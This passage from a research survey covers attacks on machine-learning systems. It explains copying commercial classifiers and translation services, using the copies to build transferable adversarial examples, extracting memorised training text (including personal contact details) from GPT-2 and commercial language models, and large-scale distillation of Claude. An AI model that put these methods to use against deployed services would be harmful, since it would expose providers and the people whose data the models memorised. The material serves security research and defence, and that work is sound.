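3. For each image x with label y, the attacker computes the gradient of the copy's score for y and creates a new image, x′ = x + λ sgn(∇ₓ q(y | x)), where q is the copy's score and λ is 0.1.
4. The attacker adds the new images to the set and returns to step 1.

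The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new images lie in the directions that change the copy's score fastest, and the target's labels show whether the copy is right about them. Each round doubles the set, so n starting images require n × 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. The researchers also tried sending random noise, but copies trained on the answers failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit.

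The researchers made two changes to use queries more efficiently. After several rounds in the same direction, many pixels reach their minimum or maximum value, so the researchers periodically reversed the sign of λ. In a test on their own neural network, this raised the copy's fidelity from 78.01% to 89.28% after nine rounds. After the third round, they also extended only 400 randomly chosen images per round, so that the set stopped doubling. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400, although fidelity fell to 82.90%.

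The researchers made the adversarial examples by changing every pixel's value by ε = 0.3 in the direction that raised the copy's loss. The table shows how often the target mislabelled the altered images.

| Target | Accuracy on unaltered images | Queries | Errors using neural network copy | Errors using logistic regression copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, from 150 test images | 94.97% | 9,600 | 84.24% | not tested |
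| MetaMind, from 100 hand-drawn digits | 94.97% | 6,400 | 78.72% | not tested |
| Amazon | 92.17% | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon, with both refinements | 92.17% | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google | 92% | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google, with both refinements | 92% | 2,000 | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| Google | 92% | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The researchers drew one set of starting images on a laptop trackpad to test whether the attack needed images from the same collection as the training set. The copy made from these drawings labelled 67.00% of test images correctly, compared with 81.20% for the other MetaMind copy, but its adversarial examples worked nearly as often. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was a form of logistic regression, which probably explains why a logistic regression copy did so well after only 800 queries.

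These error rates depend heavily on the size of the change. In a test on one of the researchers' own models, the error rate was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. A change of 0.3 is large for a black-and-white digit, since it can reduce the contrast between the brightest and darkest pixels from 1 to 0.4. A person can still read the digit, but a similar change would be much easier to notice in an ordinary photograph. When the researchers attacked a model they had trained themselves on colour images of traffic signs, the error rate at ε = 0.3 was between 64% and 69%.

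The researchers told all three companies about the attack but do not report any fix. The weakness lay in the models the services produced, not in the software around them, so there was no single bug to repair.

### When a copy works better than the original

A copy can be a better basis for adversarial examples than the target itself. Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit-recognition model that they had hardened by adversarial training with changes of 0.15 per pixel. With attack changes of 0.3, the hardened model mislabelled 10.12% of the images when the changes were computed from its own gradients and 38.54% when they were computed on a copy. With changes of 0.4, the rates were 43.29% and 71.25%.

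They call the cause gradient masking. The training had flattened the model's gradients close to ordinary images, so they no longer pointed towards the nearest class boundary, but the boundary was still there. The copy learned roughly where the boundary was from the target's labels, without learning the misleading gradients. Defensive distillation, which retrains a model on softened versions of its own scores, likewise blocked attacks computed on the protected model but not those computed on a copy.

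Adversarial training with larger changes did work. After training with changes of 0.3, the model mislabelled only 1.31% of images altered by the same amount using a copy of the model, and 10.30% of those altered by 0.4. An owner needs to test a defence both with white-box access and with attacks made using a copied model, because a defence that only hides the gradients can look much stronger than it is.

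### Copying three translation services

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) attacked commercial translation services. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German translations and trained a copy of each service on the sentence pairs. The services returned only text, with no scores. The researchers estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

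They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human translator's.

| Text | Google | Copy | Bing | Copy | Systran | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 32.4 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| Talks | 32.0 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

Copying may be most valuable for languages with little public data. On Nepali-to-English translation, Google's system scored 22.1, the copy 22.0, and the best public system 15.1.

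A good translation can be worded in many ways, so similar quality does not prove that a copy behaves like the original. The researchers therefore computed BLEU between the outputs of the two systems. On news, the copies scored 65.6 against Google, 67.7 against Bing and 69.0 against Systran. The researchers had no direct reference point for these scores, but in their own German-to-English experiments, two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. Copies of one of those models scored between 63.2 and 69.7 against it, even when they had a different architecture or were trained on a different kind of text. Training on a model's outputs can therefore produce a closer match than repeating its original training.

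The adversarial examples were harder to make than with images, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. The researchers represented each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They replaced a fragment with the one whose embedding e′ minimised

e′ · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the attack's loss on the copy with respect to the original fragment's embedding. This is only an approximation, so they ran the 50 best candidates through the copy and kept the one that worked best. They used this search for two attacks on individual sentences. In a targeted flip, a small edit makes the service replace one chosen word with another. For example, changing a temperature in an English sentence to 102°F made Google translate it as 22°C. In the other attack, a string of near-gibberish still produces an offensive or threatening translation.

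| Attack | Service | Success on copy | Share of those that also worked on service | Share of all attempts that worked on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Gibberish | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Gibberish | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Gibberish | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

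The last column is the product of the two before it. Each row comes from only 200 sentences, so the differences between services may be due to chance.

These rates are lower than the ones for digits, but the two studies defined success differently. In the digit study, any wrong label counted, including labels that would have been wrong without the attack. A targeted flip counted only if the service made one particular mistake. An attacker may also need only one sentence that works, which would take about five attempts on average at a success rate near 20%.

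Phrases designed to disrupt any sentence worked better. One word, repeated seven times at the end of a sentence, changed Systran's translation almost completely. The new translations scored 5.46 BLEU against the originals, while adding seven random word fragments gave a score of about 60. Another phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests.

To measure how much the copies helped, the researchers also made adversarial examples on a translation model trained on public data without any of Google's answers. These examples worked on Google 8.8% of the time, which the researchers describe as about half the rate for examples made on the copy.

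Wallace and colleagues reported the problems to all three companies and deleted their copies and data. They confirmed that the published examples worked in April 2020 but did not report any later fixes. They also sent the companies a possible defence, in which the service generates 100 alternative translations and returns one that is still accurate but pushes a copy's training in the wrong direction. In a test on their own model, the strongest setting reduced the transfer of gibberish attacks from 38% to 27%. Some transfer would remain under any such defence, since the rate was 11.5% even between two models trained on separate halves of the data. The defence also made the service slower and its translations slightly worse.

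### What makes an example transfer

A simple approximation explains why copying helps. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an input x, and h the gradient of the copy's loss. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the direction given by h raises the target's loss by approximately

ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| sᵢ,

where sᵢ is +1 if g and h have the same sign at pixel i, and −1 if they do not. With white-box access to the target, every sᵢ would be +1. If the signs agree on pixels that account for three-quarters of the total Σ|gᵢ|, the change has half that effect. With an unrelated model, the agreements and disagreements would roughly cancel out.

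Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, find that whether an attack transfers depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the attacker's model is. Their experiments with many types of classifier confirmed both factors. The target's vulnerability corresponds to Σ|gᵢ|, which is large when small changes to the input strongly affect the loss. The complexity of the attacker's model probably matters because a very flexible model's gradients can change sharply from one point to the next, so they may be a poor guide to the target's.

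Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the copies' gradients with those of the target's. The signs agreed more often than chance, mainly at the pixels that matter for recognising a digit, and the agreement grew as the copies trained on more answers. Copies whose adversarial examples transferred less well also had fewer pixels where the signs often agreed. This fits the approximation, although the researchers call it an intuition and leave a formal treatment to later work.

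Adversarial examples can transfer well even from a copy that is not very accurate. On the traffic signs, examples from a copy with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from copies with 71.42%. The choice of architecture had more effect. With changes of 0.4, examples from copies with convolutional layers fooled a digit model 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 54% for copies without them. The researchers conclude that architecture has a limited impact, and the gaps did narrow with larger changes. But Zhou and colleagues later found much wider gaps on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a poor choice of architecture can make an attack much less effective.

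The approximation also fails when a defence masks the gradients. In that case g is close to zero at x, so the formula predicts almost no effect, even though the loss can rise steeply a short distance away.

### A mail filter that revealed its scores

In 2019, researchers at the security company Silent Break Security copied part of Proofpoint's email filter. The US research organisation MITRE describes the attack in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that it still updates. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. The researchers sent many emails through it, collected the scores and trained a small neural network to predict one of them from the words in an email. This score usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer emails.

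They then used the copy to find which words most affected the score. Words such as "asset" and "calculation" raised it, while words such as "software" and "unsub" lowered it. According to MITRE, the researchers used this to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably and let through.

The weakness received a number in the public list of software vulnerabilities in March 2020. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a copy of the entry, classifies it as an "incorrect comparison". That category normally covers programming errors and does not describe the problem very well, since the filter could have worked as intended and still given outsiders enough information to copy it.

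Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the attack achieved. The company rated its severity at 3.7 out of 10. It said the copied score was an intermediate result that did not directly decide whether an email was blocked, and that the engine behind it detected only spam, not viruses or malware. Most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient in real time. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would become outdated. MITRE's account and Proofpoint's can both be true if the emails got past a filter that relied only on the older engine, but neither gives the share of malicious emails that reached an inbox.

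Proofpoint recommended changes to customers' settings instead of issuing a new version. An outsider could obtain scores by emailing nonexistent addresses, because the customer's mail server might return the message with the headers attached. Customers could prevent this by having the filter reject unknown recipients first, and they could also remove the scores from the headers. Proofpoint said that removing the scores would not make the filter less effective. These changes stop attackers from obtaining more scores, but do not affect copies they have already trained.

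### An intrusion that replaced extraction

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, tested an internal service on the Azure cloud platform in an exercise that MITRE dates to 2020. The team logged in with a valid account, then found and took the model file and the training data. It used both to prepare adversarial inputs offline, checked that the inputs worked on the live service, and then used them to disrupt the service.

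Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) reports on a talk by Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft about what appears to be the same exercise. The model decided which physical machine should run each customer's software. The team looked for requests that would make the model put too much work on one machine. The team then sent such requests from a different account and ran programs that used as much processing power and memory as possible, which stopped other software on that machine from working properly.

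Anderson's account differs from MITRE's on one important point. He said the team could read the training data and parts of the system that collected them, and used these to build its own version of the model, which was probably not identical to the real one. If so, the attack reversed part of this report's central sequence, because the team used training data to build the copied model and then used the copy to produce adversarial inputs.

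The team worked offline partly because it did not know how the live service was monitored. Because it had the training data, it did not need to send thousands of queries that might have attracted attention. Neither account describes a specific fix. Anderson advised companies to protect their training data as well as their models, and to add simple checks, such as making sure that a model does not assign more work than a machine can handle. Such a check would limit the damage no matter how the attacker had obtained the model.

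### What each attacker needed

MITRE also describes a 2021 exercise in which Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors. The product extracted measurements from each file on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud. The researchers worked out which measurements the model used, had the product label a collection of harmless and malicious files, and trained a copy on the results. They then used the copy's gradients to alter malicious files without removing the harmful code. Most of the altered files escaped detection.

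| Target | Source of the copy | What the attackers had beforehand | Role of the target's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit models at MetaMind, Amazon and Google | Labels | 100 to 150 images of digits | Not needed, though some starting images came from the same collection |
| Google, Bing and Systran translation | Translations | Millions of sentences in the source language | Not needed |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Scores in email headers | Emails to send | Not needed |
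| Kaspersky's malware detector | The product's verdicts | A collection of files and the measurements the model used | Not needed |
| Microsoft's Azure service | The model file or a model rebuilt from training data, depending on the account | A valid account | Taken and used to prepare the attack |

MITRE and the translation researchers disagree about the data the researchers started with. MITRE describes them as gathering data similar to what the services had used. Wallace and colleagues write that they did not know the services' training data, and that commercial companies were not allowed to train on the sentences the researchers used. They also found that the services translated these sentences no better than unfamiliar ones, which suggests the companies had not trained on them.

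In the first four cases, the attackers could easily find or write suitable inputs, so recovering training data would have helped them little. The attackers used the target's training data only in the case of the internal cloud service, where requests are harder to imitate. Reconstructing training data might therefore be most useful to an attacker who has stolen a model that handles specialised inputs outsiders rarely see.

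Some exercises used only part of the chain. In 2025, the security company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were unencrypted, and the researchers captured others after the app had decrypted them. This gave them white-box access without any queries, but MITRE does not mention adversarial examples in this case. MITRE's own red team fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern designed on a stand-in model. The team had trained the stand-in on public data instead of the service's answers, so it was not a copy of the service's model.

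### Attacks outside research

MITRE classifies each case in its catalogue as either an exercise or an incident. In the July 2026 release, every case in which someone prepared adversarial inputs on a copied or stolen model is an exercise. Some incidents involve copying and others involve evasion. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that three Chinese companies had trained their own language models on Claude's answers, but their aim was to reproduce its abilities, not to fool it.

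Criminals who wanted to fool a model used simpler methods. In December 2022, Norton's researchers found adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The attackers appeared to have altered company logos by hand. This got the websites past the model that detects imitations of known brands, but other parts of the system caught them. Another man got past ID.me's identity checks by wearing the same wig in a selfie as in the photo on a forged driving licence. He obtained at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits before he was caught.

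These cases suggest that criminals can often get what they want without copying a model. But the lack of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that nobody has used the full chain. The model's owner sees only the queries and, later, some unexpected mistakes. If the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, the owner may never connect them to the mistakes.

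## Recovering training text from language models by generating and testing

Reconstructing training data from a classifier takes an elaborate search, because the classifier outputs only labels or scores. A language model outputs text, and occasionally reproduces a passage from its training set. An attacker can easily collect a large amount of this output, but then has to find the few training passages in it. Membership inference can help, so the attacker chains two steps, first generating candidate passages with the model and then using a membership test to select the likely training data.

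### Generating and ranking passages

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it generates text by repeatedly choosing one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. Memorisation means that the model's weights encode a training sequence and give it a very high probability, while extraction means that the model reproduces that sequence. Researchers usually measure extraction by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether the next 50 match the original exactly, which an attacker who doesn't have the documents can't do.

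Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed how to manage without them. Their target was GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they used only its output and the probabilities it gave to pieces of text. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker has the model write 200,000 passages of 256 tokens each.
2. The attacker scores each passage for signs of memorisation.
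3. The attacker removes near-duplicates and keeps the highest-ranked passages.

The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a passage of n tokens:

P = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned probability 1 to every token. Ranking passages by low perplexity is the same as the simple loss attack on classifiers and has a similar weakness, because GPT-2 also gives high probabilities to text that is merely predictable, such as one phrase repeated many times or the numbers from 1 to 100.

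Carlini and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One option was the perplexity of a smaller version of GPT-2, which has less capacity to memorise rare passages. Another was the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a standard program that greatly shrinks repetitive text. If a passage is hard to compress but GPT-2 predicts it easily, the passage was probably in GPT-2's training data.

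In the made-up figures below, both passages have a perplexity of 2, so perplexity alone can't separate them. A higher score makes a passage more suspicious.

| | One phrase repeated 64 times | Someone's contact details |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on GPT-2, P | 2 | 2 |
| Compressed size | 240 bits | 4,800 bits |
| Score: compressed size / log P | 346 | 6,925 |
| Perplexity on smaller model, P′ | 2.2 | 20 |
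| Score: log P′ / log P | 1.1 | 4.3 |

### Results on GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues tried six scores for ranking passages and three ways of starting them. GPT-2 either started without a prompt, chose its first 20 tokens more randomly to make the passages more varied, or continued the first few words of web pages. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers picked 100 candidates from the 1,000 highest-ranked passages. They searched the web for each candidate, and OpenAI then checked all 1,800 against the training data. The table shows how many of each 100 contained memorised text.

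| Score | Started from nothing | More random start | Started from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Comparison with smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Comparison with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Comparison with compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50 tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Comparison with lower-case version | 53 | 22 | 60 |

These figures add up to 734, but some passages appear under more than one score, so only 604 are distinct. That count is a loose lower bound on what GPT-2 had memorised, because the researchers checked only 1,800 of the 600,000 passages they generated.

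Most of the recovered text was harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licences. But 46 passages other than news items named individuals, and 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. All of the recovered text came from public web pages, although some of the pages had since disappeared.

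Some of the memorised text appeared in only one document, but often many times within it. One web page in the training data listed links to Reddit discussions, many of them repeatedly. Of the 13 links that the paper shows, GPT-2 reproduced all ten that appeared at least 33 times and none of the three that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version of GPT-2 reproduced none of them without extra hints. Repetition and model size therefore seem to increase memorisation.

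An attacker would not have OpenAI's help with checking. They could search the web for public text, but for private text they would have only the ranking, and even the best combination was wrong about a third of the time. A high rank alone is therefore weak evidence that a passage is real. GPT-2 also mixed memorised facts together. One passage described a real murder but named the victim of a different crime as the killer.

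In 2023, Carlini and other researchers adapted the attack to image generators. They took the captions of 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images from each. They treated many near-identical images among the 500 as a sign of memorisation, and confirmed about 100 close copies of training images. This test needs no probabilities, but the researchers used captions from a public training set, which someone attacking a private model would not have.

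### Why the same tests look useless elsewhere

Other research suggests that membership inference is too weak for this job. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of public models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. On a mixture of all the training sources, the compression score reached only 0.515 against the largest model, and the best attack reached 0.558. Computer code was the only type of text on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

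Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, developers usually train large language models on an enormous dataset only about once, so each document leaves little trace. Second, texts outside the training set overlap with texts inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared somewhere inside it, as did 76.9% of those in computer code. Earlier studies reported better results, often because the texts outside their training sets were newer than those inside, so an attack could succeed by detecting a text's date.

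The two sets of results are compatible, because the AUC is an average and, as with classifiers, can hide a few extreme cases. Suppose a model has memorised 1% of its training records so well that they outrank every non-member, and treats the other 99% exactly like new text. The AUC is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505,

which looks like guessing. Yet in a test with 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members, the 1,000 highest-ranked records would all be members. An attacker who wants some training text needs only the top of the list, whereas someone asking about a particular document needs the test to work on that document.

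This can't be the whole explanation, because Duan and colleagues found similarly poor results when they allowed a false-positive rate of only 1%. The generation step probably matters at least as much. Carlini and colleagues tested passages that GPT-2 had generated, which are much more likely to be memorised than documents drawn at random from the training set. GPT-2's training also made about 12 passes over the data.

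Generation and membership inference also make up for each other's weaknesses. Duan and colleagues point out that membership inference needs candidates to test, while extraction needs a way to tell whether its output is genuine. But the membership test may miss passages that the model reproduces with small errors. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in training documents, membership inference attacks classified the altered documents as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that such altered text can still contain the sensitive information.

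### Members that a model will not reproduce

A stronger membership test doesn't necessarily find more text that an attacker can extract. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used the shadow-model attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which compares models trained with and without each record. This takes so much computation for language models that earlier researchers had mostly avoided it. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

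Under normal training conditions, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It rose when a model was trained on the same data repeatedly, reaching 0.797 after ten passes for a model with 140 million parameters. For a model of the same size trained on its data only once, 713 of the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data were in it, compared with about 500 expected from guessing.

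They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and calculated how likely it was to continue with the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, the probability was only about 1 in 100,000. An attacker who wanted a 90% chance of seeing that continuation at least once would need

n = log 0.1 / log(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 230,000 attempts.

The membership attack tests whether training on a record made it more probable, while extraction depends on how probable the record is now. Training might raise a passage's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, which would be a clear sign of membership, but the model would still almost never generate it. These models were much smaller than commercial ones, which probably memorise more, so the result is weak evidence of how much text an attacker could extract from a commercial model.

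*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite problem in models that predict DNA sequences one base at a time. The models reproduced training data, but the ranking failed to select it. The study extracted 39 sequences with substantial training content, but choosing the output with the lowest perplexity in each run gave 27 candidates, none of which met the study's matching criterion. Nearly all of the 27 were too simple or repetitive, much like the repeated phrases that received misleadingly low perplexity on GPT-2. An attacker has to adapt the score to the type of data, and may not know that the score has failed.

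### Later training stages and commercial models

After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune a language model on a much smaller dataset, often going through it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace of its data than pretraining does, and that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models more vulnerable to membership inference. This is worrying because a company might fine-tune a public model on its customers' records.

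Barbero and colleagues reported in 2025 that publicly available models readily reproduce training examples from these later stages, often in slightly different words, so a search for exact matches misses most of them. They also trained another model on the recovered examples, and it gained a meaningful part of the original's abilities. This reverses the first two steps of the central sequence, since the training data was recovered first and then used to help copy the model.

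Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined weak signals from individual paragraphs and found that existing membership inference methods can work on whole documents and collections. This could help a publisher find out whether a developer trained on its archive, but it wouldn't help an attacker decide whether a single generated paragraph came from the training data.

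Extracting a long passage from a model can itself prove that the passage was in the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial models whose developers have not fully disclosed their training data. The researchers chose books that they suspected were in the training sets, mostly ones that a public model had memorised, and compared the models' output with the real text. In some cases, they extracted an entire book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They treat a long, nearly word-for-word match as evidence that the model was trained on that text, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. They make no claim about the parts of a book that they did not extract.

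This evidence is much stronger than a high rank in a list of candidates. But the researchers already had the books, so the method is better suited to copyright disputes than to discovering unknown private text.

### Large-scale copying of language models

Equation solving can recover part of a commercial language model. In 2024, Carlini and other researchers used the fact that a typical model computes its scores for the next token as

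s = W h,

where h is a list of d numbers representing the text so far, and W is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the score lists for all possible prompts lie in a d-dimensional space. An attacker who collects more than d of them can find d by counting how many are linearly independent, and can then recover W up to an unknown d × d transformation. For less than $20, the researchers did this for two of OpenAI's older models, with d equal to 1,024 and 2,048. One layer can't write text, however, so it gives an attacker nothing to use in a generate-and-test attack.

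Commercial rivals have instead trained their own models on another model's answers, a form of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that OpenAI has called attention to this practice since early 2025. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* dates OpenAI's letter to 12 February 2026, and notes that many people accuse the US developers themselves of training on others' data without permission.

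Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger totals for some of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
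|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax, which Anthropic believes set up a reselling service to collect such records. These figures and attributions come from Anthropic's own investigation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new measures had cut the volume of data collection by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and that Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

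None of these disclosures describes anyone recovering Claude's or an OpenAI model's training data from a copy. The companies wanted abilities such as coding, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's September report does describe exposed personal data, but it came from the companies' customers, not from Claude's training set. According to the report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Xiaomi sent it saved conversations. These contained names, email addresses and internal company information.

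A copied language model could contain some of the original's training text, because the copy may train on answers in which the original reproduces memorised passages. Even if only one answer in a million contained such a passage, 151 million exchanges would include about 150 of them. But a copy is unlikely to memorise a passage it has seen only once, and the company that made the copy could instead search its saved answers for them. Copied classifiers can also leak information about records that were not among the queries, but the disclosures do not mention any test for this in language models.

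Recovering training text from a copy would make more sense for an outsider who has the copy's published weights but not the saved answers. The outsider could run the generate-and-test attack on their own computer, with access to every probability. They would have difficulty working out where a passage came from, because the company that made the copy also trained it on other text, much of it probably from the same websites that the original's developer used.

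The outsider could compare the copy with a version from before it was trained on the original's answers, much as Carlini and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a smaller model. A passage that only the copy predicts easily probably came from those answers. The outsider would still have to show that the original had memorised the passage rather than composed it.

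## Systematic tests of which attacks strengthen which

Most of the chains described so far come from researchers who were trying to improve one attack and found that a second could help. In two recent studies, researchers instead started with a list of attacks and investigated which ones strengthen which. The first study tested four pairings on the same image classifiers. The second proposed a rule for predicting whether a pairing will work and tested five of the rule's predictions.

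### Four pairings on the same classifiers

In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), Yugeng Liu and colleagues studied four attacks: adversarial examples, membership inference, attribute inference and property inference. In each pairing, a supporting attack helps a main attack at one of three stages:

- preparation, for example by showing the attacker what data to collect;
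- execution, by supplying an extra measurement while the main attack runs;
- evaluation, by correcting the main attack's results afterwards.

They tested three network architectures on CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and Places (indoor and outdoor scenes). Their toolkit, CoAT, lets other researchers substitute their own attacks, models and data. The table shows the share of correct answers for one of the architectures, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. The property was the proportion of training images that showed animals, and the attribute was whether a particular image showed one.

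| Stage | Supporting attack | Main attack | Main attack alone | With support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Property inference | Attribute inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Execution | Adversarial examples | Membership inference | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Execution | Adversarial examples | Property inference | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Evaluation | Property inference | Membership inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

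The two membership results have different starting points because the attacker had a shadow model in one test and part of the real training set in the other.

### Distance to an adversarial example as a sign of membership

Both execution-stage pairings use a by-product of making adversarial examples, namely how far the attacker has to move an input before the model changes its label. For logistic regression, *LDL* (2022) gives the distance from an input x to the boundary between the two classes as

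(w·x + β) / ‖w‖.

The numerator equals log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's score for the class it chooses. An input with a score of 0.9 lies 2.2/‖w‖ from the boundary, and one with a score of 0.999 lies 6.9/‖w‖ away, about three times as far. Models tend to be more confident about their training records, so those records tend to lie farther from the boundary. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) therefore classifies a record as a member if its distance exceeds a threshold, and counts the distance as zero if the model gets the record wrong.

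Neural networks have no such simple formula, so the attacker makes an adversarial example and measures its distance from the original record. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, did this on an overfitted CIFAR-10 model using only its labels. The average distance was 1.0755 for members and 0.1102 for non-members. They allowed up to 15,000 queries per record, but the results stabilized after about 2,500. The gap was smaller for models that had trained on more data and fitted it less closely.

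A copied model can preserve the difference in distance between members and non-members. Li and Zhang also had the target label the attacker's own images, trained a copy on those labels and ran membership inference on the copy. Against the same overfitted model, this attack reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for calling a record a member whenever the target labelled it correctly. The copy had not been trained on any of the test records, yet the members were usually farther from its boundaries too. The order was reversed in one of 12 comparisons.

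Li and Zhang's direct attack used only distance as evidence. Liu and colleagues combined the distance with evidence that membership inference already uses, such as the model's scores. They measured the distance with an attack that changes square patches of the image at random positions when they had black-box access, and by following the model's gradients when they had white-box access. They also used the distance as additional evidence in the attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which compares shadow models trained with and without the record.

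The rise in accuracy from 66.4% to 85.1% looks much less impressive at a low false-positive rate. The table shows how many of every 1,000 members each attack on ResNet18 found when it wrongly flagged one non-member in 1,000. Each cell gives the number without the distance, then the number with it.

| Membership attack | CIFAR-10 | Places | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, with shadow model | 4 → 6 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 3 |
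| Black-box, with part of training set | 4 → 73 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 9 |
| White-box, with shadow model | 3 → 879 | 1 → 501 | 2 → 7 |
| Shadow models with and without the record | 120 → 144 | 13 → 88 | 78 → 283 |

The 85.1% comes from the attack in the first row. It classified most images correctly, but could identify almost no members with confidence.

The jump from 3 to 879 in the white-box attack is hard to explain by memorisation. The ResNet18 model labelled 67.7% of new images correctly, so many non-members should also have been some distance from a boundary. The results were also oddly similar across all three architectures. The white-box attacks with distance found 868 to 902 of every 1,000 members on CIFAR-10 and 486 to 501 on Places. A difference in how the experiment processed members and non-members might account for part of this. The gains in the last row are more plausible, and the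 one on CelebA is still large.

Distances can help property inference because models trained on different proportions of animals should have boundaries in different places, which would change the distances for a fixed set of images. With 100 shadow models, the attack was correct on 89 of 100 target models without the distances and 96 with them. The researchers estimate that reaching 96 without the distances would have taken at least 300 more shadow models. The gain of seven models is small, but accuracy rose for every combination of architecture and dataset. On CelebA it rose only to between 60% and 63%, not far above guessing.

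### An attribute attack that gave only one answer

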